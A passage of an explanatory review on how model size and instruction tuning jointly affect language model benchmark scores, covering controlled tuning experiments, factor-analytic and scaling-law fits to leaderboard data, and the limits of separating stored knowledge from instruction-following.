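A line fitted to models from several families can look far more precise than the data justify. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied models that call software tools. When a call fails, the program running the model usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt. Gumaan measured how this changes the probability that the model will write the same failed call again, and gave every model the same failed calls. Using each model's own errors would have given larger models a different test, because their mistakes are rarer and harder.

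The failed call became more likely in all six models. The table gives the rise in its log-probability, where a rise of 1 means the call became about 2.7 times as likely.

| Model | Parameters | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 23.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 12.4 |
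| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 13.9 |

Within SmolLM2, larger models were less prone to this error, but the pattern is uneven across families. Qwen2.5-0.5B did as well as a SmolLM2 model three and a half times its size, and much better than the slightly larger Qwen3-0.6B. A line through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against treating this as the size at which error messages start to work as intended. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and the largest model in the study has only 1.7 billion.

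Gumaan instead bases the claim about size on comparisons within families, but SmolLM2 is the only family in the study with more than one size, so the claim has narrow support. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, including the failed call in the prompt raised the call's log-probability by 21.7 in the smallest SmolLM2 model and 11.7 in the largest. Marking the call as a failure added about 2.2 in both. The larger model copied less, but there is no sign that it made better use of the error message.

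All six models were instruction-tuned, so the trend could come from the larger SmolLM2 models gaining more from tuning. Checking this would require testing the base models.

### Two sizes, before and after tuning

Adding the base models gives a two-by-two design, with a small and a large model, each tested before and after the same tuning. If S₀ and S₁ are the small model's scores before and after tuning, and L₀ and L₁ are the large model's, the four scores give these contrasts:

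| Contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L₀ − S₀ | Effect of size before tuning |
| L₁ − S₁ | Effect of size after tuning |
| S₁ − S₀ | Effect of tuning on the small model |
| L₁ − L₀ | Effect of tuning on the large model |
| (L₁ − L₀) − (S₁ − S₀) | Interaction: how much more tuning helps the large model |

The interaction also equals the change in the size gap, (L₁ − S₁) − (L₀ − S₀). Tuning usually uses far less text than pre-training, so it probably changes a model's stored knowledge much less than its use of the prompt. The size gap before tuning still does not measure knowledge alone, because a base model also has to work out what the prompt requires.

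An interaction between model size and tuning can appear even when tuning improves instruction-following equally in both models. Suppose the small model knows 60% of the answers and the large one 80%, and tuning raises the share of prompts each obeys from 50% to 90%. If a score is the product of the two shares, the small model gains 24 points and the large one 32. The 8-point interaction arises because the large model knows the answers to more of the prompts it newly obeys. Comparing ratios avoids this problem in the example, since both scores rise by a factor of 1.8.

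OpenAI's work on InstructGPT is an early case with all four scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They first trained the models on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked model outputs, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train each GPT-3 model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model at every size to make comparison easier.

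The best-known result is that human raters preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the untuned 175-billion-parameter one. This compares S₁ with L₀, so both size and tuning differ. Tuning the small model therefore improved its ratings more than making it 135 times larger would have. The result does not show that the small model knew as much as the large one, because raters judged overall quality on prompts like those from OpenAI's customers. Only about 15% of those prompts were questions, and most were requests for open-ended writing.

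Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests, and three of them give very different interactions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. In TruthfulQA, it answers questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and is scored here by the share of its answers that are both true and informative. In DROP, it answers questions that require reasoning about a passage. The tuned models in the table are the final InstructGPT versions.

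| Test | 1.3B base | 1.3B tuned | 175B base | 175B tuned | Size gap before | Size gap after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 23.2 | 25.5 | +2.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.3 | 28.5 | 25.1 | 68.9 | 5.8 | 40.4 | +34.6 |
| DROP | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | −9.3 |

On HellaSwag, almost the whole size gap existed before tuning. The program scores this test by the probability the model gives to each ending, so the model does not have to follow a format. On TruthfulQA, most of the gap appeared only after tuning. On DROP, tuning lowered both scores and nearly erased the large model's advantage. The base models contradict two conclusions that someone would draw from the tuned models alone: that size matters enormously for truthful answers, and that it hardly matters for reasoning about a passage.

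The interaction also depends on the prompt. The TruthfulQA figures in the table come from a prompt with six sample questions and answers, which gave an interaction of 34.6 points. The interaction fell to 14.1 points when the prompt instead told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and to 4.9 when the prompt included both the samples and this instruction. A tuned model that follows the instruction gives more answers that are true but uninformative, so better instruction-following can lower its TruthfulQA score.

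Tuning can also make little difference to a task that consists of following an instruction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on removing offensive words from a sentence. With tuning, accuracy went from 1.0% to 1.6% for models of about 350 million parameters, and from 38.5% to 35.6% for models of 175 billion. The gap between the two sizes was 37.5 points before tuning and 34.0 after. The 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could be due to chance.

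### When tuning helps only some sizes

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google reported the opposite result to InstructGPT's success at 1.3 billion parameters about six months before it, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and called the tuned model FLAN. To see how the benefit varied with size, they tuned models with 422 million and 2, 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on kinds of task they had left out: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions without a source text, and common-sense reasoning.

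Tuning substantially improved the two largest models and made the three smaller ones worse. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that learning the 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, leaving little for new tasks, but they did not test this explanation. InstructGPT was trained on far more varied requests, and raters judged its responses to requests similar to those in its training, so the two results do not conflict directly.

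Instruction tuning improved the 137-billion-parameter FLAN model on most tasks given to it as instructions, but on only three of seven tasks that mostly amounted to completing a sentence. Tuning on the same data without written instructions worked much less well. Both findings suggest that most of the benefit came from learning to follow instructions rather than from a general gain in ability.

The effect of instruction tuning varies among later models. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tuning improved the scores of the larger Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B on an English multiple-choice test, but not those of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models did not always score higher, as the Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters scored 74.5% and the one with 72 billion scored 54.0%. The test did not use a chat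 template, which can badly hurt a tuned model's performance, so the results may understate the benefit of tuning. The paper calls the comparisons descriptive rather than causal.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured how far models share internal representations across languages and found that tuning had the largest effect in the smallest model. Tuning raised one index of sharing from 0.21 to 0.84 in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, but by only 0.02 to 0.07 in larger BLOOM models. In Qwen3 models, the index changed by at most 0.03. The larger BLOOM models and all the Qwen3 models already shared representations before tuning, so they had less room to improve. Tuning can therefore look ineffective in large models because their scores are already near the ceiling, and scores near zero can similarly hide its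 effects in small models.

### Better style, more wrong answers

A tuned model can look much more capable without knowing more. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models also imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time, and the version with the most imitation training 81%.

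Factual accuracy did not improve to match. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Factual questions with ChatGPT's short answers | 22 | 27 | 5 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that models trained to imitate ChatGPT pick up its style but not its factual accuracy, and that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data. The comparison between the two LLaMA models is fairly clean because both were pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens. The smallest model in the study was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, so the full size range mixes two families.

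The scores probably exaggerate the loss of factual accuracy. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a model that has learned to write conversational answers may give the right fact and still be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a conflict between the conversational training and the tests. The gains in the last row support this reading. The training for that row used about 6,000 questions, too few to teach the models most of the facts in the test but enough to teach them to answer briefly. Some of the apparent difference in knowledge between the rows is therefore probably a difference in answer format.

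Tuning can also increase the number of wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues studied GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, including six BLOOM and three Llama 2 models in both base and tuned versions. They asked questions about addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, with 15 phrasings for each area, and classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The larger, tuned models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to phrasing. But they avoided fewer questions, often giving a plausible wrong answer instead, and still failed on some questions that people find easy.

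Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a loss of reliability, which is fair from a user's point of view, but it does not mean that the models knew less or had become less cautious. Their "avoidant" category includes replies that continue the text without answering, as base models often do. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers, guesses wrongly on the rest, and answers half the questions. It gives 30% correct answers, 20% wrong answers and 50% non-answers. If tuning makes it answer 95% of the questions, those figures become 57%, 38% and 5%, although its knowledge has not changed.

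### Abilities that seem to appear with size

The same problem affects claims that some abilities exist only in large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. A small model might fail a test for such an ability because it lacks the ability, or because it cannot work out the task from the prompt.

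Lu and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent emergent abilities are in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the weights. On this view, a sudden gain with size mostly shows that larger models use prompts better. A two-by-two experiment can help test this if it also varies whether the prompt includes worked examples. If a large base model fails without examples but succeeds with them, and tuning removes the need for examples, then the base model's difficulty was in using the prompt. The model must still have had the knowledge or skill the task requires, so the result would not show that the ability was only in-context learning.

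The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training a model on text in a new language. When the language switched abruptly, the model lost almost all of its in-context learning ability within 2,000 training steps. It could still gain knowledge of the new language, but it performed poorly on later tasks because it could no longer use the prompt.

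### The same fine-tuning from 135 million to 14 billion parameters

Recent studies, including some on persuasion, apply one fine-tuning recipe to models of many sizes. Oh and Gobet did this in August 2026 with base models from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to predict each person's next choice in Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They scored the models by the average negative log-probability of the actual choices, so lower scores are better.

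Fine-tuning improved the score of Qwen3 0.6B from 0.731 to 0.528, and that of Qwen3 14B from 0.647 to 0.509, where lower is better. Oh and Gobet conclude that fine-tuning matters about ten times as much as size in these experiments. That ratio uses the gap between the two models after fine-tuning, which was 0.019. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 0.084, so fine-tuning the smaller model helped only about 2.4 times as much as switching to the larger one.

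They also tested the models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size improved the score:

| Models and experiments | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

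Fine-tuning removed most of the larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but little of it on new ones. A comparison that tests models only on the kind of task they were fine-tuned on can therefore miss a large difference between them. The models may also score similarly on familiar experiments because people's choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them.

The amount of fine-tuning also affected the result. Oh and Gobet left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, whose rank setting determines its capacity. A 0.6-billion-parameter model with a rank of 64 scored 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank of 4 (lower is better). The smallest model that could match a 70-billion-parameter one had 8 billion parameters at rank 4 but only 0.6 billion at rank 32.

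These results are weak evidence about instruction-following. When Oh and Gobet removed the task instructions from the transcripts, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When they also hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did worse than chance. The models relied mainly on the content of each trial, so similar scores from models of different sizes do not show that those models would follow a new instruction equally often.

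### Why identical tuning can have unequal effects

The same data can suit one size better than another. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions contained long reasoning with frequent reflection, and another contained short, direct reasoning. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests:

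| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 27.0 | 73.0 | 46.0 |
| Short reasoning | 34.2 | 59.3 | 25.1 |

Both rows compare models from the same family, trained on the same problems, yet the performance gap between sizes is almost twice as large in the first. Neither figure is a better measure of the effect of size. Long reasoning also worked less well than short reasoning for the other models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, but better for all those with 7 billion or more. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to learn from long solutions, because a small model with specialist mathematical training had less trouble with them. If so, a model's knowledge can affect how much it gains from tuning, and comparing models before and after tuning cannot cleanly separate the effects of knowledge and instruction-following.

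Li and colleagues also changed the training method with size, updating all the weights of models below 14 billion parameters but training only adapters for those above it, with a learning rate ten times as high. Such changes are often necessary, since a setting that works at one size can fail at another. Ouyang and colleagues likewise chose a different learning rate for each size of InstructGPT. Using identical settings could handicap one of the models, but choosing the best settings for each means they are no longer trained the same way.

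The amount of tuning data can also differ. Token counts in Zhou and colleagues imply that the tuned BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters received about 0.5 billion tokens of extra training, while the one with 1.7 billion received 8.4 billion. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) applied the same recipe to several small models, but Falcon3 was tuned on fewer examples. Its format made the prompts longer, and the researchers had to drop the roughly 15% of training examples that exceeded the length limit.

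Many studies also start from models that their developers have already tuned. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives the same further training to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Any earlier differences in how well these models follow instructions may remain after this training. Starting from base models avoids this problem, but a small model may still learn less from the same examples.

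Researchers could instead tune each model until it reached the same score on a separate test of instruction-following. The small model might need more examples or simpler ones, and the extra training could also teach it facts or improve its reasoning. Because the models' training would no longer be identical, researchers would need to check that tuning had changed only instruction-following.

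## Statistical models fitted to the scores of many released models

Few research groups can afford to train models at many sizes for an experiment, but public leaderboards already hold the scores of thousands of released models on the same tests. Several teams have used these scores to infer a few underlying skills and to estimate how each one changes with model size. The teams agree that instruction tuning greatly improves scores on a dedicated test of instruction-following. They have been less successful at isolating stored knowledge, and two of the analyses lead to opposite advice on whether mathematical skill needs more parameters or more text.

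### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study human intelligence. People who do well on one arithmetic test tend to do well on others, and the method explains such correlations by a small number of skills that no test measures directly. Statisticians call these latent skills, or factors. Each test has a loading on each skill, a number that expresses how strongly the skill affects the score. With two skills, the model is:

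score = average + (loading 1 × skill 1) + (loading 2 × skill 2) + remainder

Suppose three tests have the loadings in the first two columns below, and the two skills are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations.

| Test | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Rotated skill 1 | Rotated skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Algebra | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Capital cities | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.57 |

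Multiplying two tests' loadings on each skill and adding the results gives the correlation between the tests. Arithmetic and algebra have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74, while arithmetic and capital cities have a correlation of only 0.18. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to a set of loadings that would produce them.

The last two columns give exactly the same correlations as the first two but suggest different skills. The first two look like mathematics and geography, while the last two look like a general ability that helps equally on every test and a leaning towards mathematics and away from geography. Researchers cannot tell from the scores which description is right. Switching between such descriptions is called rotation, and researchers usually choose the one in which each test depends on as few skills as possible, because its skills are the easiest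 to name.

A factor may also reflect model size rather than a skill. If two otherwise unrelated abilities each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size, tests of them will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and the analysis may treat size as a shared "skill". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that latent factors can easily pick up size and training data by accident in this way. It also lists survivorship bias as a reason to doubt that the usual statistics carry over from people to language models. If companies release only the models that score well, the released models are not a fair sample.

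### Three factors in 29 early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation in scores. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning. The table shows how each factor correlated with the logarithm of model size and with whether a model had been instruction-tuned.

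| Factor | Correlation with log size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Language modelling | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Neither stored knowledge nor instruction-following appears in the list, partly because of the choice of tasks. None of the 27 tasks was a dedicated test of instruction-following. A cognitive scientist on the team had labelled three tasks as tests of knowledge, but two loaded on comprehension and the third, TruthfulQA, loaded on reasoning. The team had also dropped the version of a factual quiz in which models answer from memory, because it was so similar to the version that supplies the relevant passage. Comparing the two versions would have been one of the better ways to distinguish knowledge from comprehension.

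The results are also fragile because there are so few models. The three factors fitted the correlations poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, when researchers usually want at least 0.90. However, a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in much the same way. Two models, the largest InstructGPT models, also had a disproportionate influence. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.0. Leaving those two out of the published factor scores cuts the correlation between tuning and reasoning to about 0.2. Both were tuned and very large, so it is hard to separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

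### Sloth: skills that depend on size and training text

Burnell and colleagues extracted the factors first and then correlated them with size. *Sloth* (loosely short for "skills scaling laws"; Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) includes size in the statistical model from the start, in order to predict a large language model's scores from the results of a smaller one in the same family.

The first of Sloth's two equations treats performance on a test as a mix of skills. With three skills, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, it is:

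r = b + λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃

Here b reflects how easy the test is, and the λs are its loadings. The result, r, can be any number, so a further step converts it to a score between the level of pure guessing, γ, and 100%:

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

On a test with four options, γ is 25%. Raising r from 0 to 1 then lifts the score from 62.5% to about 80%, while raising it from 3 to 4 lifts the score by only 2 points. Sloth therefore accounts for both lucky guesses and the ceiling on scores, which can make equal gains in skill look unequal.

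The second equation gives a model's level of each skill in terms of its number of parameters, s, and its number of training tokens, t:

θ = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

The three βs differ between skills but are the same for every family. The third allows extra parameters to help more, or less, when a model was trained on more text. The intercept, α, is different for each family and each skill. It captures everything a family's models share that the equation leaves out, such as the quality of the training text, the architecture and the post-training.

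Maia Polo and colleagues count the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model as two families, so the effect of tuning is the difference between two intercepts. They therefore assume that tuning has the same effect at every size, which means the interaction in the two-by-two design would always be zero on the scale of skills. The FLAN experiments show that this assumption can be badly wrong, because tuning improved the large models and harmed the small ones.

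The intercepts also limit how well Sloth can estimate the effect of the amount of training text. In a family like Llama 2, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text, the intercept absorbs whatever they gained from it. The effect has to be estimated from families whose models were trained on different amounts of text, or from differences between families in how much they gain from size. There are fewer such comparisons than one would expect from the number of models.

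The first equation also makes the strong assumption that one skill can make up for another. Suppose a test has loadings of 1 on both knowledge and instruction-following, and a model is at +2 on knowledge and −2 on instruction-following. The two cancel out, so r is 0 and the model scores 50% on a test without guessing. If a correct answer requires both the fact and the right format, as in the product formula, the same model should score about 0.88 × 0.12, or 11%. Sloth is therefore least suited to tests that mark badly formatted answers wrong.

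### What the three skills respond to

The data came from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face tested open models on the same questions. They cover 30 model families and 12 benchmarks, but the named skills come from only the 15 families with results in both versions. Maia Polo and colleagues chose three skills because that number gave the best predictions for the combined leaderboards.

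| Skill | Main benchmarks | Response to size and training text | Response to instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | Mostly size, with a small effect of text | Mixed: up in some families, down in others |
| Knowledge | ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | Strong effect of both | No clear effect |
| Instruction-following | IFEval | Some effect of both | Large gain in every family shown |

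Tuning changed instruction-following much more than model size and token count did across their whole range in the data. Size and token count influenced knowledge more than they influenced the other two skills. These results are roughly what one would expect if pre-training supplies the facts and post-training teaches the model to use a prompt.

Sloth predicted scores well when the researchers hid all but the smallest model of a family, doing about as well as, or better than, a version that treated all the benchmarks separately. Much of the information in the twelve benchmarks therefore overlaps. But accurate predictions can't show whether the skills have the right names. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that rotating the skills leaves every prediction unchanged, as in the example with capital cities. They used a standard rotation designed to give a simple pattern of loadings, and they describe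 the names as their own subjective interpretation.

### How well the names fit

"Knowledge" is the most doubtful of the three names, and "common sense" would be better. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, HellaSwag is about everyday scenes, and Winogrande tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. All three need some background knowledge, but only ARC requires much that would appear in an encyclopedia. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, load on reasoning instead. None of the 12 benchmarks resembles Li's quiz on obscure facts or the biographies of invented people. The strong effect of size on Sloth's "knowledge" is therefore poor evidence about parametric knowledge.

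The instruction-following skill has a clearer meaning, but it is based mainly on one benchmark, IFEval. IFEval gives models instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times. The program does not check whether the content is true, so a model that knows little can still get a high score. Few other common benchmarks measure instruction-following with so little help from stored knowledge.

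IFEval still measures only part of the ability to follow instructions, because a simple program cannot check many ordinary requests, such as a request to be tactful. A model may meet IFEval's requirements and still fail to pick a wrong answer on purpose, the task that Farajidizaji and Raina gave their Qwen models. Some IFEval tasks also require other abilities, such as the counting and planning needed to use a word exactly four times. Sloth's "instruction-following" factor depends on this one benchmark, so it is hard to distinguish from the benchmark itself. Sloth's finding that tuning improves "instruction-following" is therefore close to a finding that tuned models score higher on IFEval.

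The results also depend on the number of skills in the model. With only two, instruction-following blends into the other skills, and the effect of tuning on it can no longer be seen. With four, Maia Polo and colleagues report that their interpretation of how instruction-following depends on model size and training text no longer holds, but tuning still has a large effect, so the benefit of tuning is the more robust of the two results. An earlier method based on principal components, another way of summarising correlated scores, also produced an instruction-following dimension from the same data, though its other dimensions did not match Sloth's one for one.

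### Fixing the meaning of each skill in advance

Several of the same researchers later tried to remove the ambiguity. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) assigns each skill an "anchor" benchmark that depends on that skill alone. The anchors are MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction-following, HellaSwag for common sense, and BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles, for logical reasoning. This rules out other rotations, because rotating the skills would make an anchor depend on more than one of them. The drawback is that instruction-following is then defined as whatever IFEval measures.

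The dataset was also much larger, with 285 models from 170 families. Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, and they supply standard errors, which Sloth lacks. Both the proof and the standard errors assume that the statistical model is correct and that families are independent. Independence is doubtful because the analysis counts a fine-tuned model and its base as separate families, and many models on the leaderboard are versions of the same few base models. The standard errors are therefore probably too small.

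| Coefficient (standard error) | Mathematics | Instruction-following | Common sense | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log size | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.11) |
| log tokens | 0.77 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.08) | 0.45 (0.15) |
| log size × log tokens | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.15 (0.03) | −0.04 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.05) |

Cai and colleagues conclude that instruction-following has a weaker link to size and data than the other skills, which they find unsurprising because it often comes from post-training. The last row complicates this. Instruction-following has by far the largest interaction, so the effect of size on it depends on how much text a model has seen. The size coefficient of 0.19 applies only where log tokens is zero. The paper's recommended model sizes imply that this means 1 trillion tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion, the coefficient becomes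 0.19 + 0.154 × log 15, or about 0.61. The effect of a tenfold increase in size is then:

| Skill | Gain at 1 trillion tokens | Gain at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Instruction-following | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Common sense | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.5 | 1.6 |

At the longer training run, which is more typical of recent models, size affects instruction-following about as much as it affects mathematics. Even this comparison is rough, because each gain is measured in standard deviations of how much families differ in that skill. Tuned and untuned models count as different families and differ greatly on IFEval, so one standard deviation of instruction-following may be a large step, which could partly explain a small coefficient.

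Comparing Yi-1.5 with Yi-1.5-chat, the version tuned for conversation, shows the effect of tuning more directly. The chat models were clearly better at instruction-following and differed little on the other three skills. If anything, tuning slightly helped with mathematics. Sloth had found no consistent effect of tuning on reasoning.

### Opposite advice from the same leaderboards

Both teams used their equations to work out the best model for a fixed training budget. At roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, they recommend:

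| Skill | Sloth | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (part of "reasoning" in Sloth) | 72 billion parameters, 0.45 trillion tokens | 2.8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| Common sense ("knowledge" in Sloth) | 2.2 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 180 billion parameters, 0.24 trillion tokens |
| Instruction-following | 2.2 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.2 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

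The two analyses give similar advice for instruction-following and opposite advice for the other two skills. The extreme values exaggerate the conflict somewhat, since 72 billion, 180 billion and 15 trillion are limits that the researchers set to keep the answers within the range of their data. The analyses also define the skills differently. Still, they use the same equation for how skill depends on size and text and draw on the same leaderboards.

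For mathematics, a likely reason is that the two analyses handle model families differently. Sloth gives every family a free intercept, which removes all differences between families. Cai and colleagues instead assume that the families' hidden advantages are random and unrelated to size or token count. If newer families have both more training text and better data for mathematics, as they tend to, the benefit of the better data will show up as an effect of the additional text, and the amount of text will seem to matter more for mathematics than it does. Neither paper tests this explanation.

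Cai and colleagues note that their results match the controlled experiments of Roberts and colleagues, in which factual questions favoured more parameters and code favoured more training text. The match is encouraging but loose, because HellaSwag barely tests factual knowledge and the logical puzzles in BBH also favour more parameters.

### Estimating the ceiling instead of the average

Hobbyists and small teams make most of the tuned models on leaderboards, and many of these models perform worse than they could. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how well the best post-trained models perform for a given amount of pre-training. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models.

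Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression to fit a curve that 98% of models should fall below. The method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. They chose the 98th percentile instead of the best score because the best score is often suspect. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but an obvious possibility is that test questions leaked into the training data.

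With 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, roughly enough for an 11-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, the estimated ceilings are:

| Benchmark | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% |
| BBH | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% |
| MATH (hardest level) | 54% |
| MuSR | 54% |
| GPQA | 42% |

In a separate analysis by model size and release date, the estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest on the hardest level of MATH, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for IFEval. Its 83% comes from the analysis by training compute, which covers a different mix of models and dates, so it is not directly comparable with the 94% and 52%. The change over time is large enough to affect the comparison. In the compute analysis, the estimated ceiling on MATH was only 54% for about the same amount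 of training as a 13-billion-parameter model would need.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge-heavy tests still favour large models, whereas small models have almost caught up in mathematics. This describes the scores well, but size still helps with mathematics. On the log-odds scale of their regression, the coefficient on size for the latest models is higher for MATH (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47). With size in natural logarithms, a tenfold increase from 13 billion parameters would raise the ceiling on MATH from 94% to 99%, and the ceiling on MMLU-Pro from 52% to 76%. The gain on MATH is small mainly because smaller models can already score close to 100%.

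Comparing base and post-trained models is more informative about the two abilities. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the post-trained ceiling. On IFEval and MATH, they scored far below it, and post-training gave the largest gains. Part of any such gain is an artefact, because the best of many tuned versions will usually beat a single base model even if tuning does nothing on average. But this applies to every benchmark, so it cannot easily explain why the gains were so much larger on IFEval than on MMLU-Pro. For models of a given size, the IFEval ceiling also rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that developers got better at post-training.

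Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six benchmarks to three principal components, which captured about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose clearly with training compute. This result and Sloth's, in which all three skills improve with size, can both be true because the same scores can be described in different ways. In the example with three tests, suppose size improved mathematics and geography equally. Described as separate skills, both would grow with size, but if the same scores were described as a general ability and a leaning towards mathematics, only the general ability would grow.

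### Why these models cannot isolate the effect of one factor

All these regressions describe models that developers chose to build and release. A coefficient on size summarises how larger released models have differed from smaller ones, after adjusting for the other variables in the equation. It would give the effect of adding parameters if nothing else that affects scores varied with size. Family intercepts help, but they remove only what all the models in a family have in common, so distillation and leaked test questions can still bias the coefficient if they affect some sizes more than others. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn readers not to treat their plots of small models catching up as a controlled law of how scores depend on parameters.

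Adding more models would narrow the standard errors but would not remove these biases. Better statistics alone would not separate knowledge from instruction-following either, because both have usually improved together as developers released larger models trained on more text and with better post-training. No leaderboard records what a given model would have scored if only one of the two had improved.

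Cai and colleagues' 95% prediction intervals contained nearly all the held-out scores of large models, so a developer could reasonably use the regressions to predict a planned model's MMLU score. But the regressions don't show how much of any improvement would come from the model knowing more and how much from it following the prompt more often. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes what the prompt asks for, or which facts are available to the model, while keeping the model the same.

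## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the question

A researcher can hold a model's stored knowledge fixed by asking it the same question twice and changing only the instruction. The first prompt asks for the answer as usual, and the second asks for a transformed answer, such as twice the correct number or a deliberately wrong option. If the model answers the first prompt correctly and gives the same answer to the second, it had the knowledge it needed but did not follow the new instruction. This differs from putting false information in the prompt, which tests whether a model relies on the prompt or on its stored facts.

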